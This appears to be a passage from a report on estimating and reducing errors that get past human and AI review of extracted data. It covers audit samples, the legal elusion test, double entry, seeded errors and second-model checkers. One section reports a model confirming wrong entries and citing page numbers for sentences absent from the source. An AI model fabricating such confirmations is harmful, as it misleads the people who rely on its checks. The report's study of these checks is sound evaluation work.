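This makes the overall estimate less precise, widening the margin of error from about 0.5 percentage points to 0.7. But it also shows the organisation that about 0.4% of its unflagged account numbers are wrong, with an interval of roughly 0.1% to 1%. Even the lower end exceeds the break-even rate, so clerks should check every account number, provided they rarely introduce errors into correct ones. The same method works for new suppliers or recently redesigned invoices.

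### Hiding the AI's value from the checker

A checker who can see the AI's value is doing dependent verification, and errors are even easier to miss in an audit sample because they are rare. A checker who caught 77% of them, the rate calculated earlier for a queue with 2% errors, would report an error rate of 1.0% instead of 1.3%, and the organisation would estimate its flag recall at 75% instead of 70%. If the checker caught only half, as some survey coders did, the recall estimate would be 82%.

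A larger sample can't correct this bias and only makes the wrong figure look more precise. Seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among the real items, can show how many errors a checker misses.

Reading values afresh takes longer, and the checker will sometimes misread or mistype one. If that happens for 1% of values, a sample of 1,970 would contain about 19 false errors and 26 real ones, and the estimated rate would rise to 2.3%. So whenever the two values differ, a second person should compare both with the document, without knowing which came from the AI. This won't catch an error that the checker and the model both made, such as copying the subtotal instead of the total.

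### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have long used a version of the audit sample. In many lawsuits, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and there may be millions to search. Software ranks the documents, and reviewers read from the top until they find few relevant ones. The elusion test then estimates how many relevant documents remain among those nobody read. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* defines the sample as a random selection from all documents not due for human review or disclosure.

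*Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in a real Irish legal case about a failed insurer, with claims of about $1 billion. Barristers used a leading commercial tool to search 169,000 documents for ten topics. The researchers then estimated recall, the share of relevant documents found, in two ways. For the elusion test, the barristers judged a sample of unread documents, and an independent reviewer also judged that sample. For the blind test, an independent reviewer judged samples of both read and unread documents without knowing the earlier decisions.

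*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports somewhat different blind-test figures for the same work. The table gives both versions for the six topics that had a blind test.

| Topic | Blind test (O'Halloran and colleagues) | Blind test (Harbison and colleagues) | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewer |
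|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 73% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 25% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 43% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 59% | 91% | 40% |

According to O'Halloran and colleagues' figures, the original reviewers' elusion test overstated recall by 16 to 36 points on five topics and understated it on one. In the other version, the gap on topic 3 almost disappears. Two of the researchers developed a rival tool that did better in the comparison, so they had an interest in showing that the commercial tool's recommended test was unreliable. However, the large gaps on topics 1, 7 and 9 appear in both versions.

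Harbison and colleagues blame incentives. Reviewers know that finding few relevant documents in the sample will make their own work look complete, so they may judge relevance more strictly, even unintentionally. That can't be the whole explanation, because the independent reviewer's results were higher than the original reviewers' on three topics. The incentive is still a reason not to let the team that chose the threshold check the audit sample.

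The elusion test also assumes that reviewers judged every document they read correctly. ACEDS uses an invented case to show how reviewer errors can distort the recall estimate. Reviewers mark 250,000 documents as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and leave 4 million unread. A sample suggests that 2% of the unread documents (80,000) are relevant, so recall seems to be 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. But further samples show that 10% of the documents marked relevant are irrelevant, and that 40% of those marked irrelevant are relevant. The reviewers have therefore found 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, and recall is 37%.

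A 40% error rate is an extreme assumption, but the problem can be large in practice. ACEDS reports that in Redgrave's study (2026), an elusion test, which samples only the unread documents, found no relevant ones and showed 100% recall. A blind sample of the whole collection showed 64%, so the losses came from documents that people had read and misjudged. ACEDS also reports that judges in two large US cases, one against Uber and one about insulin prices, rejected proposals to sample only the unread documents. In both cases, the article's author has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit from stricter tests.

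The same mistake is possible in extraction. If clerks caught only 67% of the flagged errors, as participants did on average in the emissions experiment, the whole process would correct 47% of the model's errors. An organisation that combined the log with an audit sample of unflagged fields would calculate about 62%, and it would need the sample of reviewed fields to detect the overestimate.

### Official statistics and financial audits

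Statistical offices face a similar problem with survey returns. In selective editing, staff check only the returns whose suspected errors would most affect the published totals. Survey statisticians have proposed drawing a probability sample from the rest, in which every return has a known chance of selection. If a sampled return had a 1-in-50 chance of selection and overstated a firm's turnover by €2,000, that error would count as €100,000 in the estimate. This method estimates the distortion in the total as well as the number of errors, so it would suit an organisation worried that one supplier's amounts are always €100 too high.

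Financial auditors also use software to pick out suspicious transactions. Under *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024), issued by the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, auditors who investigate these items should determine whether the items, alone or together, indicate misstatements or weaknesses in the company's controls. Auditors who select specific items for testing should also consider the rest. If there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a misstatement material to the accounts, alone or combined with others, the auditors should perform procedures that address that risk.

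Small errors can therefore matter in total, as when each of one supplier's invoices is recorded €100 too high. The rule does not prescribe a random sample, though, and lets the auditor choose the procedure.

Some accounting firms asked what an auditor must do when software analyses every transaction and flags none. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer because circumstances vary. It did say that an auditor who has matched invoiced quantities with shipped quantities may also need to examine a sample of outside evidence, such as purchase orders and cash receipts. The absence of flags is therefore not automatically enough. Under the amended standards, the reliability of digitised documents also depends on the controls over their conversion.

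According to the PCAOB, the amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year covered for calendar-year companies. They bind auditors and do not require a company to sample its own unflagged invoice fields. They also do not address matters specific to AI.

### Rare errors, changing documents and unclear sources

Sampling is a poor way to find rare but very expensive errors. Suppose one unflagged field in 10,000 contains a mistake that costs €50,000. The 92,400 fields would contain about nine such mistakes, costing over €450,000 in total, but a sample of 1,970 would have only an 18% chance of including at least one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30,000 checks. It makes more sense to check every field where such a mistake is possible, or to compare it automatically with a trusted record, such as a list of suppliers'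 confirmed bank accounts.

An estimate also goes out of date. In the earlier example, a supplier moved a column and unflagged errors rose from 1,200 to 2,200. A monthly sample of 300 would then contain about seven errors instead of four, but it would contain seven or more in about one month in ten even if the system hadn't changed. With a sample of 1,970, the expected number would rise from 26 to 47, which is hard to miss. An organisation that can't check that many items every month could concentrate its checks on new suppliers and on the weeks after a model update.

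The checkers' standards can also change. Harbison and colleagues found that reviewers gradually developed different ideas of what counted as relevant. At one point in a four-person review, one barrister was marking 97% of documents as relevant while two other reviewers were marking 15% and 3%. Pairs of reviewers judged some of the same documents, which quickly exposed such differences but did not stop them. Extracted values usually leave less room for opinion, but having two people check some of the same fields would show whether a rise in the error rate came from the system or from a stricter checker.

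When the source is ambiguous, even careful checkers may disagree about what counts as an error. Pairs of barristers agreed on as many as 97% of documents for one topic, but on as few as 56% in one review of another topic. For one vaguely defined topic, the elusion tests put recall at 98% and 100%, because reviewers could justify calling almost anything irrelevant. If an invoice prints both an "invoice amount" and an "amount payable", the organisation should decide which one it wants before anyone checks the sample. Cases that remain disputed can be counted separately. If a sample of 1,970 fields contains 26 clear errors and ten disputed fields, the estimated error rate is a range from 1.3% to 1.8%, before allowing for sampling error.

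## Review designs that have been tested

An audit sample lets an organisation estimate how many errors get past its flags and reviewers, but the organisation corrects only the few errors in the sample. To reduce the rest, it has to change how people review the flagged fields or which fields they review. Even perfect review of the flagged fields would leave 1,200 of the 1,528 errors in the running example. Researchers have tested several designs, mostly on typed questionnaires and research papers. Consultants recommend others without reporting any test.

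### Entering the data twice

In double entry, a second person types the data from the source without seeing the first version. Software compares the two versions, and somebody checks the source wherever they differ. In an extraction system, the AI's value would be the first version. The clerk would see an empty box beside the invoice, type the total, and learn what the AI had read only if the two values differed. Most review screens use visual checking, in which the clerk compares the stored value with the document by eye.

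*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of checking entered data. The researchers gave 38 students 20 paper forms and a spreadsheet of the forms' 680 entries, with deliberate errors added to the spreadsheet. Some students retyped all the entries, some compared the forms with the spreadsheet by eye, and others looked at the spreadsheet while a supervisor read the forms aloud.

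| Method | Students | Average errors left among 680 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 19 | 0.47 |
| Reading aloud | 7 | 1.14 |
| Visual checking | 12 | 12.42 |

Visual checking left about 26 times as many errors as double entry, a statistically significant difference. (The poster's abstract gives 14 times, which doesn't match the poster's averages.) Too few students tried reading aloud to show whether it differed from the other two methods. The task was close to a clerk's, since somebody else had made the entries and the students knew they were looking for mistakes.

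In a larger experiment with a similar result, *Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011), 195 students entered 30 forms by double entry, by single entry with a visual check, or by single entry alone. Visual checking produced about 30 times as many errors as double entry and was not significantly better than no check. Their errors gave two thirds of the students who checked by eye the wrong value for a standard measure of a questionnaire's reliability.

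Professional staff make fewer mistakes, so they have less to gain from double entry. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled results from medical studies published between 1978 and 2008. The error rate was 0.29% for single entry and 0.14% for double entry, a twofold reduction rather than a thirtyfold one, though the two figures come largely from different studies. Garza and colleagues also cite error rates of 16% to 30% for human inspection in other fields. If clerks missed that share of the flagged errors in the running example, they would leave about 460 to 840 uncorrected instead of 280.

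Some researchers doubt that double entry is worth its cost. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry* examined four trials of a drug against intestinal worms and found that double entry reduced errors but had little effect on the trials' results. Typing mistakes tend to be scattered and partly cancel out, so removing them could be less useful than removing a model's wrong-column errors.

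*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact* calls such control "an avoidable cost" in its full title. It reports better results from electronic filters, which found 11 wrong ages in 416 questionnaires, than from a random check, which found one in 800. This is a good reason to let rules choose what people check first, but the paper doesn't count the wrong ages that the filters missed.

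*A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* describes a large health survey that combined flags with independent data entry. Health professionals typed the answers from every questionnaire, and a technical team scanned the same forms using software that highlighted answers it could not recognise for a person to deal with. The researchers then compared the two databases and used the paper forms to settle any disagreements. The first comparison showed inconsistencies in 2.67% of answers. Comparing the databases could reveal answers that the software had misread but not highlighted.

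If clerks retype only the flagged fields, double entry can raise the catch rate but won't catch unflagged errors. It should also protect correct values, because a typing mistake would disagree with the extracted value and prompt a second look. If retyping a field takes 15 seconds longer than checking it by eye, the 7,600 flagged fields would need about 32 extra hours.

Retyping all 92,400 unflagged fields would take 1,540 hours at a minute each and remove most of the reason for using AI. Retyping only the fields where errors are costly is more realistic. At €30 an hour, a minute spent retyping a bank account number costs €0.50. If 0.4% of the unflagged account numbers are wrong, as in the earlier audit sample, and each error costs €400, retyping avoids an average of about €1.60 in error costs per number.

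### Double extraction from research papers

Working independently has a much smaller advantage when people extract data from a research paper, where they must first find the right number, than when they type from a form, which requires little judgement. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) summarises two randomised trials that compared double extraction with extraction by one person and verification by another. Buscemi and colleagues (2006) found error rates of 14.5% with double extraction and 17.7% with verification. Li and colleagues (2018) found 15% and 16%.

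In the second trial, double extraction took about an hour longer per article. Verification using software that linked each value to its place in the article had an error rate of 17%. A box on the page showing where the AI found a number may therefore make checking more convenient but not more accurate.

Zhu and colleagues ran a third trial, with 100 postgraduate students in China. Each student extracted four numbers from each of 20 reports of medical trials. Pairs of students then compared their answers and discussed the differences until they agreed.

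| Reports with at least one wrong number | Before comparison | After comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 65% | 45% |
| Trials of other treatments | 60% | 40% |

Comparing answers removed roughly a third of the errors and took a median of 27 minutes for ten reports. No group simply rechecked its own work, so part of the improvement could have come from looking again. Errors can remain because two people who don't see each other's answers can make the same mistake, or because they can agree on the wrong answer when they discuss a difference.

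This probably explains why the two kinds of experiment give such different results. Retyping catches slips because the person has to read every character. It helps less when the source is confusing, because the second reader may be confused in the same way. For invoices, double entry should work well on misread digits and less well on the choice between "invoice amount" and "amount payable".

There is little evidence for such a common practice. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* found only one study comparing extraction methods and none on training reviewers. Newer trials have added evidence, but they mostly concern medical research.

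Hiding the proposed value also adds more reviewing time when the model is good. In *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials*, reviewers took a median of 16.4 minutes to extract the data from a paper by hand and 13.8 minutes to review and amend the output of an older machine-learning tool, so starting from an empty form would have added less than three minutes per paper. In the trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, where Claude supplied the first draft, reviewers saved about a third of the time.

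A model can also replace the second human rater. *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction* reports that the model needed 3.5 hours for work that took human raters 25 to 30 hours. A person still has to extract everything once, so this design suits an organisation that now pays two people to read each document but offers little to one whose staff have already stopped reading most of them.

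### Answering before seeing the AI's value

A design similar to double entry but cheaper requires reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. Other versions delay the AI's answer or show it only on request.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested all three versions in 2021 with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong AI suggestions with these designs than when they were shown the suggestion and an explanation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An organisation that relied on such a step would therefore have to expect some clerks to try to bypass it, for example by typing any number to reveal the AI's.

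Kunar's finding that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the software's marks points the same way.

Answering first protects less than double entry, because the reviewer sees the AI's value before making the final decision. A clerk who correctly typed €1,224 and then learns that the AI read €1,020 may still switch to the AI's figure. A clerk may also keep a wrong first answer, since people can become attached to their own answers. Sending disagreements to a second clerk who doesn't know which value came from the AI would reduce both risks, at some extra cost.

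*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) describes a database of scientific methods that was built in this order to avoid automation bias. People first extracted 2,507 comparisons from published papers. GPT-4 then looked for supporting evidence, checked the numbers against the papers and reported whether it agreed, and a person settled any disagreement. The procedure covers every item, including those nobody had reason to doubt. Manso and colleagues didn't measure how many errors it caught, so their project illustrates the design but doesn't test it.

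Another way to interrupt quick acceptance is to slow people down only when the system is unsure. Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) tested this in *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* with 48 people, who dictated sentences, listened once to a computer voice reading back the transcript, and said whether it contained an error.

| Playback | Correct judgements | Time per sentence |
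|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| All sentences slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep before low-confidence sentences | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences was significantly better than slowing all of them. Its advantage over normal speed, the usual design, was not significant, so it may not have helped at all. The 85% also combines correct and faulty sentences, and doesn't show how many errors people missed or whether they listened less carefully to the sentences played at normal speed. Participants also had to locate the errors, and they located only 49% of them.

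On a review screen, the equivalent might be a short delay before a clerk can approve a field with a very low score. Like having the clerk answer first, this would affect only the fields in the review queue. It would not help catch an error in an unflagged account number unless the software imposed the delay there too.

### Seeded errors

Airport security has long used software called threat image projection, which adds a fictional weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. Without these images, a screener could work for years without seeing a bomb. An organisation could test the clerks who review extracted data in the same way, by changing some correct values in the review queue and counting how many the clerks fix.

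The airport practice shows that the method is workable in a repetitive job with very rare targets. But a high score on fictional threats doesn't prove that seeing them makes screeners better at finding real ones. To test that, researchers would have to compare these screeners with others who never see fictional threats. Because real bombs are too rare to count, the researchers would need to send people through security with hidden test objects.

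The prevalence effect gives some reason to expect a benefit, because seeded errors make mistakes more common. We can use the simple model from earlier to estimate how large the benefit might be. Suppose a queue holds 5,000 fields, 100 of them (2%) are wrong, and a clerk who tries to minimise total mistakes catches 77% of the errors. The organisation then adds 444 seeded errors, so that 10% of the fields are wrong, and the clerk adjusts to the new mix.

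| | Without seeded errors | With 444 seeded errors |
|---|---|---|
| Real errors that the clerk catches | 77 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Correct values that the clerk rejects | 0.2% | 0.8% |

The clerk catches about 12 more real errors but wrongly rejects about 29 more correct values. Even before counting the 444 extra checks, seeding is worthwhile only if a missed error does at least two and a half times as much harm as a needless rejection, which is probably true for bank account numbers. Telling clerks how much harm a missed error does might have the same effect without the extra checks, if they can keep it in mind during a long run of correct fields.

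Seeded errors are more clearly useful for measurement. If clerks correct 67 of 100 seeded errors, their catch rate is about 67%, with a 95% confidence interval from 57% to 75%. How well this estimate applies to real errors depends on how closely the seeded errors resemble them. People in the emissions experiment caught altered digits far more often than errors that depended on a definition, so an organisation that planted only altered digits would greatly overestimate its reviewers. The software must also restore the correct values afterwards, or the test will add errors to the database.

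Seeding errors in the queue doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors in unflagged fields. On a highlight screen, the organisation could also plant errors without flags to measure how often reviewers notice them, and perhaps to increase that rate.

### Recommendations to banks

*Another potential AI problem*, an American Banker article about bank staff who review the work of AI systems, also includes a proposal to seed errors. The consultant Leigh Coney suggests that companies periodically insert errors, record whether reviewers notice them and share the results anonymously with the team. The article cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 US bank professionals, in which 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, the most common answer.

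His other suggestions include the following:

- audits of AI output that look for errors reviewers missed, and for the reasons they missed them
- confidence ratings from reviewers before and after each check, to find people who are confident but often wrong
- rotation of review work between teams
- a weekly "AI skeptic" who looks for verification errors
- occasional reviews by outside experts

American Banker reports no tests of these designs, and the experiments described earlier give them mixed support. The sceptics in the emissions experiment caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. A designated sceptic might do the same, though nobody had told those people to be sceptical. Coney expects outsiders to catch errors because familiarity makes reviewers complacent, but outsiders also lack the knowledge of the documents that would help them recognise a wrong suggestion.

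The audits are the strongest of these proposals if they include a random sample of unflagged items. The article also quotes Patrick Hall of George Washington University, who suggests giving reviewers ownership of the work so that they care about it. That is plausible, but even a motivated clerk can't correct a field that the screen doesn't show.

### Training and warnings

Warnings about over-reliance are easy to add to any process, but the evidence for them is discouraging. *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, a workplace training module on AI, describes a trial by Puppart and Aru of a short lesson in AI literacy. The lesson did not significantly reduce students' over-reliance on wrong recommendations, but it led them to ignore correct ones more often.

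A similar effect on clerks would make the data worse. If a warning led them to spoil 2% of correct flagged fields instead of 1%, it would add 48 errors in the running example. The catch rate would have to rise by 1.7 percentage points to offset them.

General doubt about AI doesn't seem to protect people either. The same module summarises an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher graded a piece of student work after seeing a recommended grade of 5 out of 10. This was too harsh for some teachers, whose piece deserved an 8, and too generous for others, whose piece deserved a 2. Half the teachers were told that the recommendation came from a colleague, and half that it came from an algorithm.

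When the recommendation was too harsh, teachers stayed closer to it if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a colleague, and their grades were 22% further from the correct one. When it was too generous, the supposed source made no measurable difference. Yet the teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a colleague and, on average, opposed letting AI grade students.

The result shows that a group with a low opinion of AI can still defer to it. This doesn't contradict the emissions experiment, in which sceptics caught more errors, because the researchers didn't test whether the most sceptical teachers resisted more. It is unclear how much the direction of an error matters for extraction. An invoice date is neither harsh nor generous, but a caseworker might treat a figure that counts against an applicant differently from one that helps.

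A specific warning may work better than a general one. Telling clerks that the model often takes one supplier's total from the wrong column gives them something to look for, without telling them to distrust every other value. This approach is untested for extraction. It also requires the organisation to have found the pattern, which means checking unflagged fields if the model makes these errors with high confidence.

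### A second model as checker

The designs above all take up reviewers' time. A separate model that checks values against their source, like those tested in SHAM-Bench, could instead flag errors that the extraction system did not flag. The only extra work for reviewers would be checking what it flags.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only two of 39 deliberate errors. A person extracted data from ten documents on health and urban planning, then the researchers added the errors and asked Claude to compare the data carefully with the documents.

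The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four random sentences placed in the data. It missed every case where the researchers had swapped the contents of columns or rows. It also confirmed many wrong entries and cited page numbers for them, in two cases for random sentences that weren't in the document. A false confirmation like this is worse than no check if a clerk trusts it.

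The researchers made the task hard. They gave the model five documents at a time with one general prompt, to imitate a user with no special skill, and much of the data was long passages of text. An invoice system could prompt the model for one field on one page at a time. The model also dates from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a careful design could achieve now.

Better instructions help, at least with some models. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on 145 known errors in scientific manuscripts. Telling Pixtral-Large, an older model, to verify the text raised its detection rate from 14% to 25%, or from 18% to 25% when the figures were included. It still missed three-quarters of the errors. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any error in which the text reversed the direction of a trend.

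*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the test with the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Song compared reviews by the same model in a new session with reviews by GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models.

When Claude reviewed its own work twice, the two reviews together found 42.7% of the 150 errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a model from another developer raised this to 56.7%, a significant improvement. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from a more capable reviewer rather than from the difference between the models. A small, cheap Gemini model was no better than having Claude review its own work.

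Song is the only author, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment. The records of the same-model reviews lack the raw output, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain. The task also differs from checking an extraction, because the reviewers had to find faults in a text without a source document to compare it with. That is probably harder than checking a total against an invoice.

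Planted errors, however, are a mix of easy and hard ones, while a system's unflagged errors are the ones its own checks missed. A second model may make the same errors. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which, on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. A better checker may therefore find more errors overall but still repeat many of the extraction model's confident mistakes.

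In the running example, much depends on the checker's detection rate. Suppose the checker examines all 92,400 unflagged fields and wrongly marks an assumed 2% of the correct ones as doubtful.

| | Checker finds 5% of unflagged errors | Checker finds 57% of unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|
| Additional errors flagged | about 60 | about 680 |
| Additional correct fields flagged | about 1,820 | about 1,820 |
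| Flag recall for the whole system | about 72% | about 87% |
| Extra checks per error removed | about 50 | about 4 |

With the weak checker, clerks would do better to spend the time on a random sample or on fields where errors do the most harm. The strong checker would be a far better use of their time than raising the threshold, which took 15 extra checks for each error removed. Stronger models are now available and may do even better. An organisation can find out by running the checker on its own audit sample, where people have already identified the wrong unflagged values. Testing only on planted errors would probably overstate how well the checker works.

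### Which errors each design can reach

The table below shows how each design affects the terms of the error formula. A design that changes only *c* or *d* affects the review of queued items, while one that raises *r* or *u* can help catch unflagged errors. Requiring a typed correction lowered both *c* and *d*. The table omits three measures from earlier sections: bonus pay, which had no measurable effect in the emissions experiment; deferral messages, which had mixed results; and audit samples, which measure *r* without changing it.

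| Design | *r* (flag recall) | *u* (incidental catch rate) | *c* (catch rate) | *f* (false flag rate) | *d* (correct flagged values spoiled) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retyping flagged fields without seeing the AI's value | – | – | Up | – | Down | Experiments on typed forms, with smaller gains for research papers |
| Retyping unflagged fields as well | – | Up | Up | – | Down | The same experiments |
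| Answering first, then seeing the AI's value | – | – | Up | – | Unclear | Experiments on other tasks |
| Slowing the reviewer on doubtful items | – | Unclear | Possibly up | – | Unclear | One experiment with audio |
| Seeded errors in the queue | – | – | Probably up | – | Probably up | Used in airports, untested on extraction |
| General training or warnings | – | Unclear | Little change | – | Probably up | One trial with students |
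| A second model as checker | Up | – | – | Up | – | Tests with planted errors, with very different results |
| Rotation, an "AI skeptic" or outside reviewers | – | – | Unclear | – | Unclear | Recommended to banks, with no test reported |
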